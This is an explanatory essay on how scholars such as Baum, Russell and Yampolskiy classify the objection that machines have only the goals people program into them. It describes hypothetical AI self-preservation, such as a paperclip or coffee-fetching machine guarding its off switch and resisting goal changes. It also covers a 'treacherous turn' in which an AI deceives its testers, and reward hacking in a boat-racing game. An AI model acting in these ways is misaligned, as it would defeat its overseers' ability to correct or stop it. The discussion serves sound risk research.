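# How scholars classify the programmed-goal objection to superintelligence risk

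## The programmed-goal objection and its five versions

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that is much more intelligent than humans in all major respects. Seth Baum, a researcher of global catastrophic risks, gives roughly this definition in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018). Several writers, chiefly the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, have made the risk argument, which is that a superintelligence whose goals differed from ours could cause a catastrophe even if nobody intended one. A common reply is that machines have only the goals people give them, so the danger depends on somebody programming a machine foolishly or maliciously. This reply and its close variants make up the programmed-goal objection.

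A small number of scholars have studied doubts about superintelligence risk. These scholars disagree about whether the programmed-goal objection is an honest argument, a mistake about AI, a misreading, a sound criticism or a political device. Most mention it only in passing, and they often mean different versions of it.

### The risk argument

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, rests the argument on two theses about what a very capable machine would pursue. He first defines "intelligence" narrowly as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine can apply that skill to any end, so nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal (a goal an agent pursues for its own sake).

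According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom gives deliberately silly examples, such as a machine whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a complicated goal in memory, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones engineers will build, though Bostrom adds that a machine with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with humanlike values.

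Orthogonality alone is no cause for alarm, since an agent that only wants to count grains of sand might be harmless. The concern comes from instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give an agent the same intermediate ones. Bostrom lists five: staying in operation, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources. Nobody has to program these in, and Omohundro, whom Bostrom quotes, called them drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted."

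The standard illustration is a superintelligent machine whose one final goal is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. Its reasoning would run like this:

1. If someone switches the machine off, it makes no more paperclips. It therefore has a reason to prevent that.
2. If someone rewrites its goal, its later self will make something else. It has a reason to prevent that too.
3. A cleverer machine with better tools makes more paperclips, so it has a reason to improve itself and its equipment.
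4. More raw material means more paperclips. When the steel runs out, other matter will do, and human bodies and farmland are matter.
5. Humans are also the ones most likely to reach for the switch, which gives the machine a further reason to remove them.

None of this requires hatred, and it may not show at first, because a weak machine may well make the most paperclips by cooperating with its owners. Bostrom writes that the behavior of a machine that calculates the digits of pi "would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to do better by destroying humanity than by cooperating.

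Giving a machine a more modest goal does not obviously help. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make only 32 paperclips. After making them, it might assign a 99.9 percent probability to having counted correctly, and another check would raise that to 99.99 percent. If checking has no downside under the machine's goal, even that tiny gain is a reason to check again. So the machine keeps checking and acquiring more equipment to check with.

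A writer in Skeptic magazine retells the paperclip story and adds that the machine is "apparently without an off switch." The writer overlooks the claim that such a machine would have a reason to stay in operation, and therefore to keep people away from any off switch it had.

For any of this to amount to a catastrophe, the machine must also be able to get power, and people must build it and turn it on. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini treat these as separate questions in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the argument written for philosophers, and advise reading the whole case as aiming for plausibility, not proof. A machine might get power by outthinking people, by running as many cooperating copies, or because people hand it control of useful things. People might deploy it because rival companies and governments are racing, or because it looks safe in development and becomes dangerous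 only in use.

These steps do not specify where the machine's goal came from. Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence would pursue, and only one relies on a goal that programmers set. Another relies on motives inherited from a copied human brain. The third, instrumental convergence, works without detailed knowledge of the final goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a commentary on his later book from the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, stresses that he supposes only that a superintelligence "could be" programmed with stable final goals.

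Other statements of the argument do refer to a programmer or designer. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a utility function (a score for outcomes that the machine tries to maximize) as "presumably, specified by the human designer." The passage appears in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. So critics who think the risk argument is about a programmer's goal did not invent the idea.

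### Five versions of the objection

| Version | Claim | What its holder rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | An AI would harm people only if someone programmed it to. | That a machine can be dangerous through indifference alone |
| Drives | Wants such as self-preservation appear in a machine only if programmers put them in. | Instrumental convergence |
| Engineer | No competent engineer would give a powerful system a single objective without safeguards. | That people would build and deploy such a machine |
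| Meaning | A system clever enough to be dangerous would understand what its instructions were meant to achieve. | That a very intelligent machine could pursue a goal its makers never intended |
| Design | The risk argument describes a machine with a goal written in code, and nobody builds real AI that way. | The picture of a programmed final goal from which the argument starts |

According to Baum's paper in the collection *AI and the Singularity* (2018), the philosopher John Searle holds the harm version. Searle focused on malice, which he thought a machine without consciousness could not have. Bill Hibbard, in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, answered that malicious motivation is irrelevant to many of the dangers. Computers that drive cars and fly airplanes can hurt people without malice, as could the paperclip machine.

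Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, holds the drives version. The psychologist Steven Pinker comes close to it in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He argues that human reasoning comes with goals such as amassing resources because natural selection produced it, and that intelligence by itself supplies no such goals. Holders of the drives version expect a machine to have such tendencies only if someone adds them, whereas Omohundro, in his definition, expects them to be present unless someone removes them.

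Pinker states the engineer version outright in a letter to the biologist Jerry Coyne, who published it on his blog as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). His objection here is that no one would ever build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips, and he points out that even his food processor has a safety guard. He concedes that such a machine, if built, "might wreak havoc."

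Bales and colleagues cite an earlier Pinker essay for a similar objection. They find the objection reasonable in principle but doubt that it is easy to act on, because even careful engineers can guard only against what they foresee, and misbehavior may be hard to foresee before a system is in use.

Pinker also makes the meaning version of the objection. In his *Tech Prophecy* essay, he calls the paperclip story self-refuting, partly because a machine able to transmute elements and rewire brains would not cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore makes the same argument at greater length.

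A defender of the risk argument can accept that the machine would understand what its makers meant but reply that it would still pursue something else. The meaning version therefore needs an added premise, that a system intelligent enough to understand the intention would also act on it. Pinker holds that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is part of intelligence, not a separate feature that engineers might forget to add. This could supply the premise, but only if human welfare is already among the machine's goals.

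According to Bales and colleagues, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon offer a stronger premise. They accept that orthogonality may hold for skill at fitting means to ends. But they think a machine would threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence that includes reflecting on its own goals. They think such a machine would seek ethical coherence and might not keep an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues reply that many intelligent people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way. That seems a fair objection to the claim that reflection reliably reforms goals, but a weaker one to the claim that it sometimes does.

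The design version is harder to attribute to a particular scholar. The same survey discusses the two who come closest. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, doubts that arbitrary goals are a useful guide. He argues that what matters is the goals future systems will actually have, which human intentions, technical limits and training will constrain. Eric Drexler argues that developers can and should build advanced AI that has no goals in the relevant sense. A practitioner today would probably put the design version as a complaint that the risk argument describes obsolete software, and neither scholar's position is quite that.

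### Where the versions conflict

These versions cannot all be true. The harm and drives versions assume that a machine has only the goals people program into it, while the design version denies that people program the goals in at all. If the design version is right, the drives version is no longer reassuring, because programmers who did not write a system's goals cannot guarantee that it lacks unwanted ones.

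Reinforcement learning, a central technique in current AI, illustrates the point. The system tries a task, receives a reward signal that scores the attempt, and training adjusts it toward whatever earned reward. The designer does not specify how to do the task. Bales and colleagues describe two such systems. One was meant to win a boat-racing game. Its developers rewarded it for collecting points, which seemed sensible, but it steered in circles collecting them instead of racing. The other was trained to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, and kept picking them up in places that had no monsters.

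The boat is a problem for the engineer version, since a competently chosen reward produced the wrong behavior. The shields are a problem for the harm and drives versions, since nobody programmed in a preference for shields. But both are toy systems that don't understand what their makers wanted, so neither result bears on the meaning version. Someone who holds the design version could even cite both as supporting evidence, because the systems' behavior came from training rather than from a goal in code.

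A reply to the meaning version can also fail against the design version. The usual reply to the meaning version is that the machine would understand its makers and still pursue the goal they wrote. This assumes a written goal, which proponents of the design version dispute. To answer them, a defender has to restate the risk argument for goals that arise in training, then show that trained systems will have goals in the relevant sense. Bales and colleagues consider that second point an open question.

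Even one author can give versions of the objection that seem to conflict. In his letter, Pinker allows that a machine built only to make paperclips might wreak havoc, but in his essay he treats the same story as self-refuting. He could reconcile the two by holding that the havoc would come from a machine too stupid to conquer anything, and he does write in the letter that a single-goal AI "is not in the least bit I." But that remark shifts the objection from what engineers would do to what intelligence is, and a reply about careless companies answers only the point about engineers.

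### Three ways to classify an objection

One way to classify an objection is by which step of the risk argument it disputes. When Pinker writes that no one would implement a machine with the single goal of making paperclips, he denies that people would build such a machine, but he does not dispute orthogonality or instrumental convergence. Bales and colleagues mostly arrange objections this way, and Baum does something similar in part of his work. The method helps judge whether an objection is relevant, which depends on whether the risk argument needs the step that the critic denies. The argument needs someone to build a dangerous machine, but not one with paperclips as its single goal, so Pinker's objection is relevant but does not refute it. Evidence about how companies behave could then show whether he is right about engineers. The method does not show whether a speaker is confused or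 insincere.

An objection can also be classified by the error it is said to contain. In MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”*, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, groups remarks from an online debate by the misunderstandings he finds in them. One of these remarks is Pinker's question about why clever robots would want to take over the world. Muehlhauser answers that Pinker has in effect accepted orthogonality and is arguing against a fear of power-hungry machines, which MIRI does not share.

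Under this method, a scholar can classify an objection as a mistake about AI, which requires knowing how the machines work, or as a misreading, which requires comparing the objection with what Bostrom or Russell wrote. An objection can be a mistake about AI without being a misreading, since a critic could understand Bostrom perfectly and still be wrong about the machines.

Sorting by error assumes that the critic made a mistake, so whoever applies the label must first prove the mistake. Proving a misreading requires, among other things, showing which text the critic was answering. Muehlhauser concedes that some participants may have been responding to arguments they had heard from other people, and a critic who answers a bad popular version of the risk argument has not necessarily misread anyone.

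The remaining method is to examine the speaker's motive. Baum distinguishes intellectual skepticism, which aims at a better understanding of a subject, from politicized skepticism, which is voiced in public for some other purpose, such as protecting an industry from regulation. Evidence about the speaker can support a judgment about honesty or political use, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true. Even honesty is hard to judge, because one remark can serve both aims and political factors can influence sincere doubters without their noticing, as Baum points out in *AI and the Singularity*.

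Both sides can question each other's motives. In his letter responding to Émile P. Torres (who then published as Phil Torres), Pinker accuses Torres of trying to make a career out of warning people about AI and calls the word "denialism" a rhetorical trick. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues more broadly that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work." Either accusation could be accurate, but that would not affect whether a paperclip machine had reason to guard its off switch.

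## Seth Baum's classification of superintelligence skepticism

Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, published two papers on doubts about superintelligence in the journal *Information* in August and September 2018. *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* examines whether people might voice such doubts for political ends, and *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* examines how to stop false claims about superintelligence from spreading. Both papers draw heavily on the study of global warming debates, in which Baum has a background. He wrote in his *October Newsletter* of that year that researchers had studied those debates in great detail and AI debates barely at all.

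Baum mentions the programmed-goal objection only briefly in both papers. He gives it one sentence in the August paper. In the September paper, he touches on it in a paragraph about consciousness and perhaps again in a list of topics he doesn't discuss. He doesn't directly state a verdict in either paper, and his remarks taken together don't show that he considers the objection wrong.

### Three classes of doubt

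In the August paper, Baum sorts skeptics by what they deny. Some deny that anyone can build a superintelligence, some deny that it is close enough to deserve attention now, and some deny that it would be catastrophic. He lists eight entries as background to his main topic and says he is not attempting a full survey.

| What the skeptic denies | Skeptic | Argument | Opposing view that Baum records |
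|---|---|---|---|
| That anyone can build it | Selmer Bringsjord, cognitive scientist | It would take a more advanced class of computing, which neither humans nor existing AI can produce. | The philosopher David Chalmers: it may not need one. |
| That anyone can build it | Drew McDermott, computer scientist | Better hardware and algorithms may exceed human intelligence, but not massively. | Chalmers: the limits may be looser than that. |
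| That it deserves attention now | Kate Crawford, AI researcher | It distracts from the harms of existing AI, such as worsening inequality. | None |
| That it deserves attention now | Andrew Ng, computer scientist | It may be possible but is too unlike existing systems to worry about yet. | None |
| That it deserves attention now | Oren Etzioni, computer scientist | Nobody is likely to build it within 25 years. | Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell: it deserves attention even if it takes longer. |
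| That it would be catastrophic | Ben Goertzel, AI developer | Its builders could give it good values and would have good chances to check them. | Bostrom: catastrophe is likely. |
| That it would be catastrophic | Jordi Bieger, Kristinn Thórisson and Pei Wang, AI researchers | Developers could train its precursor to have safe values. | None |
| That it would be catastrophic | John Searle, philosopher | An unconscious machine cannot decide to attack humanity, so people would have to program it to cause harm. | Bostrom: it could be dangerous whether or not it is conscious. |

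These classes group skeptics by their conclusions. The programmed-goal objection has no class of its own because it is a reason for skepticism, based on where a machine's goals come from. Searle's version belongs in the last class because he concludes that there will be no catastrophe. The engineer and meaning versions would probably belong there too. The design version might not fit any class, since a critic can think the risk argument describes the wrong kind of machine and still expect a trained machine to be dangerous.

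Baum also gives each skeptic's job title, because some people have more influence on public debate than others. He lists Searle as professor emeritus at Berkeley, but the university later stripped him of that title, according to Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025), and he died in September 2025.

### Searle and his neighbors

Baum puts Searle in the same class as people who reject Searle's main premise. According to Baum, Goertzel thinks it may be somewhat difficult, but not very difficult, to build a superintelligence with desirable values. (The published sentence lacks the "not," evidently a misprint.) Bieger and his co-authors hold a similar view about training. They all think the machine has values and is safe because someone took care over those values, whereas if Searle is right, it has no values and is safe unless someone programs it to attack.

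Goertzel's and Searle's positions call for very different precautions. Builders who accept Goertzel's view have to check what the machine values. Searle's view leaves them nothing to check, and a government that agreed with him would worry only about people who deliberately build killing machines. Baum lists both views under one heading and does not mention the conflict.

Searle made his argument in a 2014 review of Bostrom's book in the *New York Review of Books*. It rests on his Chinese room thought experiment of 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering one string of Chinese characters with another. His answers may convince people outside that he understands the language, though he understands none of it. Searle thinks a computer running a program is in the same position, and his argument about superintelligence then goes roughly like this:

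1. A computer follows rules without being conscious of anything.
2. Without consciousness it has no real beliefs, desires or motives.
3. To set out on its own to destroy humanity, it would need a real motive.
4. So no computer will set out on its own to destroy humanity.

Baum's summary includes a further step, that humans would therefore have to program the machine explicitly to cause harm. Searle comes close to saying this in a passage that MIRI quotes at length, part of which Olle Häggström challenges on the Oxford University Press blog. Searle accepts that "a conscious mind" could program robots to kill any human they recognize, but he denies that machines could have murderous intentions of their own. He doesn't mention other kinds of harm there, such as a machine destroying farmland because its task requires the space.

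Baum's paraphrase is the harm version of the objection. Searle's words support a narrower claim about motives, which could be true even if a machine with no inner life wiped out humanity to make paperclips. He grants that engineers design computers to behave as if they had a psychology, and behaving as if it wanted steel would be enough to make a machine dangerous. Bostrom tried to stay out of this dispute. As MIRI points out, he describes his definition of superintelligence as "noncommittal" about consciousness.

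### The tobacco precedent

In the August paper, Baum is mainly interested in why people voice doubts. He concentrates on one kind of politicized skepticism, doubt that protects risky, profitable products.

Baum's model is the tobacco industry's effort to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. In 1954 the industry formed the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and put C. C. Little, a geneticist and former president of the University of Michigan, in charge. Scientists already had substantial evidence that tobacco caused cancer, though it was less conclusive than today's. The committee promoted scientists whose work made the question look open, and major news outlets and journalists, including Edward R. Murrow, often presented the matter as a debate between two camps. In 1999 the US Department of Justice sued nine tobacco companies and two trade organizations for conspiring to deceive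 the public. It won in 2006, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2009.

The tobacco industry only had to keep the safety of cigarettes in doubt, since regulators often wait for firm evidence of harm before they act. Baum sees the same method in disputes over acid rain, global warming and industrial chemicals. In one of his cases, researchers compared ExxonMobil's newspaper advertisements with its internal documents and peer-reviewed articles and found much more doubt about climate change in the advertisements. This is good evidence of political doubt because it shows that the company told the public one thing and its own staff another.

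### Hints of politics

Baum acknowledges that he has no such evidence about superintelligence. In 2018, skeptics were not running advertising campaigns and mostly were not attacking the scholars who disagreed with them. Etzioni had quoted a comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he apologized for it. Baum does find what he calls "hints" among AI academics, public intellectuals and company leaders.

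The academics have a reason to play down grand predictions. Early AI researchers promised too much, and after the critical Lighthill report of 1973, the British Science Research Council sharply cut its support for the field. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist, warned in 2018 that large claims about AI bring investment and regulation, then disappointment and another "AI winter," a period of little interest and funding. He urged readers to marvel at AI specialists instead of fearing AI. Baum thinks such remarks may serve to protect the field. He adds that the motive was probably weak at the time, because AI was booming and researchers had little reason to fear for their jobs.

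Pinker is Baum's main example of a public intellectual. Like some well-known climate skeptics, he is a senior scholar who speaks with authority outside his own subject. Baum suspects him of starting from a story about human progress and fitting superintelligence to it. Pinker's Popular Science article *We're told to fear robots* does open with the news that people are living longer and dying less often in wars and accidents. But someone who believes in progress can sincerely doubt superintelligence, and Baum concedes that he knows of no documentation of Pinker's motives.

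The company leaders Baum names are Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook. One commentator had suggested that Zuckerberg wanted people to think of software as friendly and tame because the opposite idea threatened his business. Baum acknowledges that this may be conjecture.

In each of these cases, Baum has a public statement and a motive that would fit it, but no private document or admission to show that the motive produced the statement. He also does not connect any of the three to the programmed-goal objection. He does not report what Schmidt or Zuckerberg thought about AI goals, and the remarks he quotes from Bentley are about hype. Some of his evidence points the other way, since his 2017 survey of 45 projects to build AI with general abilities found only two that dismissed concerns about risk.

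Baum is more confident that political doubt would work if someone tried it. Nobody can run a decisive test on a technology that does not exist, and skepticism already has deep roots among computer scientists whom industry does not fund. Some of the companies involved also run the search engines and social networks where people get their information. The experts best placed to judge the risk include the people who would build the machine. He compares this to letting the agronomists who grow tobacco study its effect on cancer.

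The tobacco comparison matters most for the version of the objection that says no competent engineer would leave out safeguards. This claim is most persuasive when it comes from an engineer, who may also want to avoid regulation. Baum does not make this connection, though he predicts that a company might advertise its own safety design while casting doubt on its rivals' designs. He also cites a survey of 600 technology entrepreneurs, which found that they generally hold liberal views but tend to oppose government regulation.

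Baum describes these findings slightly more firmly in some accounts than in others, and the more cautious wording fits his evidence better. In a summary for his institute, he wrote that superintelligence skepticism is "sometimes used politically," which is firmer than anything in the paper's conclusions. In the newsletter, he returned to "small hints" of political use and saw potential for much more if regulation became a serious prospect.

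He also says that he takes no side on whether the skeptics are right. He allows that political doubt could do some good if superintelligence turned out to be harmless or regulation counterproductive. But he assumes that superintelligence deserves some attention now, since otherwise he would not have written the paper, and that assumption puts him at odds with everyone in his own second class. He also calls Pinker's comments on superintelligence flawed and poorly informed, relying on Torres, who in *A detailed critique of one section* (2018) accuses Pinker of attacking straw men. Baum offers no argument of his own about where a machine's goals would come from.

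### What Baum counts as misinformation

In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Baum shifts his focus from the motives behind claims to whether the claims are true. He defines misinformation as false or inaccurate information, or information first presented as true and later found to be false, regardless of the speaker's intentions. He reserves "disinformation" for falsehoods spread to deceive.

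Misinformation and political skepticism can therefore occur separately. If Searle is wrong, his review counts as misinformation even though he was sincere. If a company repeats a correct doubt to escape regulation, its skepticism is political but not misinformation.

Baum then distinguishes claims that are already clearly false from claims that may later turn out to be false. His example of a clear falsehood is Pinker's statement in Popular Science that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. Pinker called the idea commercially dubious and "barely coherent." Baum replies that his survey found 45 such projects, including one at Harvard, Pinker's own university. Google had bought one of the developers, DeepMind, for £400 million in 2014, and backers had pledged $1 billion to another,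 OpenAI.

Pinker was plainly wrong about the projects, and the money suggests that investors disagreed with him about the business. Baum's answer to the charge that AGI is an incoherent concept is weaker. He points to AGI's long intellectual history, its research journal and its professional society. These show that people study AGI, but not that the concept makes sense, since phrenology also had journals and societies.

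More importantly, this error about AGI projects has no bearing on Pinker's argument about goals, so the label should not be carried over to that argument. Pinker could be wrong about who is building what and still be right about why a machine would want anything. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he wrote that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself" and went on to imagine a malevolent human who designs and releases a battalion of robots. This is close to the harm version, since the danger comes from a person with bad intentions. Baum does not discuss this passage. He does write that several remarks in Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* are clearly misinformed, but he leaves the details to Torres.

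### Claims nobody has settled

Baum's main examples of unsettled claims are about consciousness and safety testing. On consciousness, he presents Searle's view that computers cannot have a motive to destroy humanity, then the reply that a computer's capacity to affect the world is what matters. He adds that an AI with no specific motive to harm people might still do so because they stood in the way of another goal. This last argument is the standard answer to the harm version of the objection, and the closest Baum comes in either paper to discussing the objection on its merits. He leans slightly toward the reply, noting that AI already outperforms humans in some domains whether or not it is conscious. But he quotes Chalmers's caution that the matter is not entirely settled, and does not decide between the two views.

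Bostrom worries about a "treacherous turn," in which a machine hides its dangerous aims from its testers until it is powerful enough to act on them. Goertzel expects testers to catch the problem before the machine can deceive them. Baum first writes that only one of these views can be correct, but then corrects himself because some systems might deceive their testers and others might reveal their aims.

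The same correction applies to much of the programmed-goal objection. Some companies might install good safeguards and others might not, so the engineer version could be true of some machines and false of others. If the harm version covers every AI system, a single crash by a self-driving car that nobody programmed to hit anyone refutes it, and Baum could call it clearly false. If it covers only superintelligence, it belongs with his unsettled claims.

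Baum never sorts the versions in this way. He mentions "the structure of AI goals" once, in a list of further examples of misinformation, and explains that he has no space for a detailed survey. He does not say which claim about goals is false or how clearly false it is. For guidance, he cites only a blog post by Häggström, Muehlhauser's essay for MIRI and an article by Torres in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. All three authors defend the risk argument. Häggström and Torres also gave Baum feedback on drafts of the paper, which is ordinary academic practice.

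Baum does not seem to use "misinformation" only for skeptics' claims. In the same list, he cites Kevin Kelly on the dimensionality of intelligence, and Kelly is a skeptic who thinks believers in superhuman AI are mistaken. On AI goals, though, his three citations all suggest that the skeptics are mistaken, and he probably thinks some of them are. But a phrase and three citations are not enough to show that he classifies the programmed-goal objection as misinformation.

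### Whether the label can be neutral

Baum writes that he wants to remain largely neutral about which claims are true. He cannot be neutral about any claim he calls misinformation, because the word means the claim is false. He openly gives up neutrality on Pinker's sentence about AGI projects and defends his choice with evidence.

Baum applies the term "misinformation" even to unsettled questions. Computers either can or cannot be conscious, so he concludes that one side must be spreading misinformation, though he doesn't say which. This is consistent, but it leaves the word with little of its meaning, because one side is wrong in every dispute over a yes-or-no question. By this standard, when physicists disagreed in good faith about whether an undiscovered particle existed, one side was spreading misinformation.

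Most people also hear "misinformation" as an accusation, and Baum's comparisons encourage this, since they include the false claims that Barack Obama was born outside the United States and that vaccines cause autism. He does warn that superintelligence calls for extra caution because the evidence is much thinner, but a reader who remembers only the label will think the skeptics' case is far weaker than Baum has shown.

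### Remedies and their risks

Baum prefers preventing misinformation to correcting it, because false claims are hard to dislodge. He describes experiments in which people hear a story and then learn that part of it is untrue. For example, the story blames a fire on volatile chemicals, and people are later told there were no such chemicals. They accept the correction but still name the chemicals as the cause.

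Baum's preventive measures include teaching prominent commentators about superintelligence, encouraging employees to resist companies that spread falsehoods, and getting journalists to focus on questions that are actually unresolved. The summary of *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* on his institute's website includes legal requirements among the proposals. In the paper, however, he doubts that they suit this subject, because the tobacco case took ten years and courts would struggle to establish the facts about a technology that nobody has built.

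Another measure is to make false claims harm a speaker's reputation. Baum's best evidence is an experiment by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, who sent letters to a random group of US state legislators. The letters warned of the damage legislators could suffer if the fact-checking organization PolitiFact caught them in a false statement. Those who received the letters were significantly less likely to make one. Baum suggests that a similar message, "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI," might work on Pinker.

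Baum sees several risks in this method. Developers who come under attack may stop listening to safety advice. The critic may gain a reputation for negativity or for wanting to restrict free speech, and a professional contrarian may enjoy the attention. He therefore recommends the method only in selected cases.

Baum does not address the difficulty that some claims about superintelligence cannot yet be checked. The legislators had reason to fear PolitiFact because its staff could check their claims, and anyone can likewise check whether AGI projects exist. But there is no way yet to check whether a superintelligence would harm people without instructions to do so, so a campaign to shame those who doubt it would punish one side of an open dispute.

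When misinformation has already spread, Baum advises considering why people find it attractive. Many people assume that humans are in control and that technology is a tool, so they are inclined to dismiss the idea of a machine turning against its makers. Baum does not link this assumption to the programmed-goal objection, but it would help explain the objection's appeal. He also finds motives on the other side, since people who have devoted themselves to preventing catastrophes, including those at his own institute, may be reluctant to accept that superintelligence is harmless. He advises speakers to begin by affirming what the listener values, for example by praising the achievements of AI researchers before explaining why superintelligence is still worth considering.

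He also recommends refutational text, a detailed explanation of what is wrong with a claim, what the truth is, and why. A meta-analysis of research in science education found this to be the most effective way to correct students' misconceptions. It requires time and attention, so Baum expects it to work better in classrooms and scholarly exchanges than on social media or television.

A writer can refute Pinker's sentence about AGI projects with one paragraph and a list of the projects. Refuting the harm version would take much longer. The writer would have to explain how a machine with a harmless task could come to treat people as obstacles, and admit that this assumes the machine has goals of its own, which Searle denies. The writer would then be arguing one side of an ongoing debate, whereas a science teacher who uses the method already knows the right answer.

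## Surveys that file the objection as a mistake about AI

Baum left the dispute about AI goals open, but Stuart Russell and Roman Yampolskiy, two computer scientists who work on AI safety, treat the programmed-goal objection as a mistake about how machines would behave. Each has collected objections to worrying about superintelligence in order to answer them. Yampolskiy has written two surveys of such objections, the second with Vemir Ambartsoumean, an independent researcher.

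### Russell's three kinds of objection

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes at length a passage from Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) on how technical audiences react when they first hear about AI risk. Russell expects three kinds of "but." The first is denial, the claim that the problem isn't real. The second is deflection, the claim that the problem is real but nobody can solve it, other things matter more, or it is best not to mention it. The third is an oversimplified solution, "But can't we just do ABC?"

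He calls some denials wishful thinking and others "more substantial," and he says some of the proposed solutions come close to the real problem, perhaps by accident. But in a sentence quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), he writes that he has "yet to see" a reasonable objection to the view that poorly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk.

Because Russell's sentence includes the words "poorly designed", Pinker could accept the view it describes. He grants that a machine built only to make paperclips might wreak havoc, but denies that anyone would design a machine so poorly. The engineer version is therefore not an objection to that view, and it could be a good argument even if Russell is right that he has never met a good objection to the view.

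Russell puts the worst arguments in a section called "Instantly Regrettable Remarks." One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Another is that horses are stronger than people and nobody asks for proof that horses are safe. Yampolskiy quotes five of these remarks, and none is about where a machine's goals come from.

The programmed-goal objection appears in a different list, the "reasons not to pay attention" to AI risk in Russell's (2017) slides for a conference talk, as "Don't put in 'human' goals like self-preservation." Yampolskiy takes the same item from a paper Russell published that year and describes it as a flawed suggestion for making AI safe, alongside putting the AI in a box and merging with the machines. The item can be both a reason not to worry and a safety proposal, because someone who thinks a machine will have a survival goal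 only if programmers give it one has little reason to worry and can also recommend an easy safety measure, leaving that goal out. It fits best as an oversimplified solution among Russell's three kinds of "but."

Russell replies that death isn't bad in itself, but "it's just hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead." A robot that fetches coffee has the same reason to guard its off switch as the paperclip machine does. It has that reason without being given a wish to survive, so leaving the wish out doesn't remove the problem. This is a good answer to the drives version of the objection.

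A machine would not necessarily guard its off switch. In later lecture slides, Russell considers a robot that is uncertain about what people want. The robot reasons that a person will switch it off only if it is doing something wrong. It doesn't know exactly what counts as wrong, but it wants to avoid it, so it should let the person use the switch. This reasoning works only if people use the switch for good reasons and the robot expects them to. Still, it shows that engineers have some influence over whether a machine guards its switch. People who hold the drives version are wrong to think that leaving out self-preservation is enough, but they are right that a machine's behavior depends partly on how people set its goals.

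Russell also rejects the opposite proposal of putting no objectives into the machine and letting it choose its own. In another set of slides, he writes that people need to "steer straight, not remove the steering wheel."

### Yampolskiy's categories

Yampolskiy expands earlier lists by Alan Turing, Baum, Russell and the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, and sorts about three dozen objections into six categories. He believes his taxonomy is the first made specifically for doubts about AI risk.

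His "priorities" category contains claims that superintelligence is too far off or that other problems are more urgent. "Technical" objections, the largest group with 13 entries, are claims about what machines can or will do. The "AI safety" category contains doubts about safety research, including doubt that anyone can make AI safe. The "ethical" category includes the view that humanity should make way for smarter beings, and the "biased" category includes the advice to keep quiet about risks to protect research funding. A "miscellaneous" category covers the rest, such as the hope that regulation will prevent any problems.

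Yampolskiy places most of the entries that resemble the programmed-goal objection among the technical ones, so he treats the objection mainly as a factual error about AI. He adapts his definition of "denial" from discussions of climate change but reserves the term for people who reject the risks of existing AI. He calls doubts about superintelligence "skepticism" because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist. Elsewhere in the survey, however, he uses "denialism" for both.

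### Why Yampolskiy thinks people are skeptical

Yampolskiy also sorts the skeptics themselves, by what he thinks causes their doubts:

- Non-experts comment on AI safety without training in it. He cites professional atheists, web developers and psychologists, and his example of a psychologist is Pinker.
- Wrong experts know AI but not AI safety. He compares them to an expert on cement who gives advice on where to put the emergency exits.
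- Professional skeptics belong to organizations that question everything. His example is Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society.
- Some skeptics don't know the literature on AI risk.
- Others have met only weak arguments for the risk, or have found a flaw in one route to disaster and stopped there. He calls them skeptics of a strawman.
- The rest have a conflict of interest or a bias. A researcher's salary, reputation and stock options may all depend on AI development going ahead without restrictions.

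He insists that skeptics are intelligent, ethical people who have made a mistake. But none of his groups fits a skeptic who knows the subject, has read the best arguments and has nothing to gain. He finds it hard to believe that an intelligent person could study those arguments and remain unconvinced.

The two groups defined by expertise make this worse. Under these rules Pinker is a non-expert because he is a psychologist, and LeCun, who helped invent deep learning, is presumably a wrong expert because he doesn't specialize in safety. That leaves only AI safety researchers qualified to doubt the risk, and many of them chose the field because they believed the risk was real. Yampolskiy has a point that someone can build neural networks for decades without thinking much about what a superintelligence would do. That is a reason to check LeCun's argument carefully, but the argument could still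 be correct.

### Yampolskiy's rebuttals

Yampolskiy says he did not set out to refute every objection in depth, and most of his replies are only a sentence or two long. Some are good answers to the version of the objection they address, but others answer a different version.

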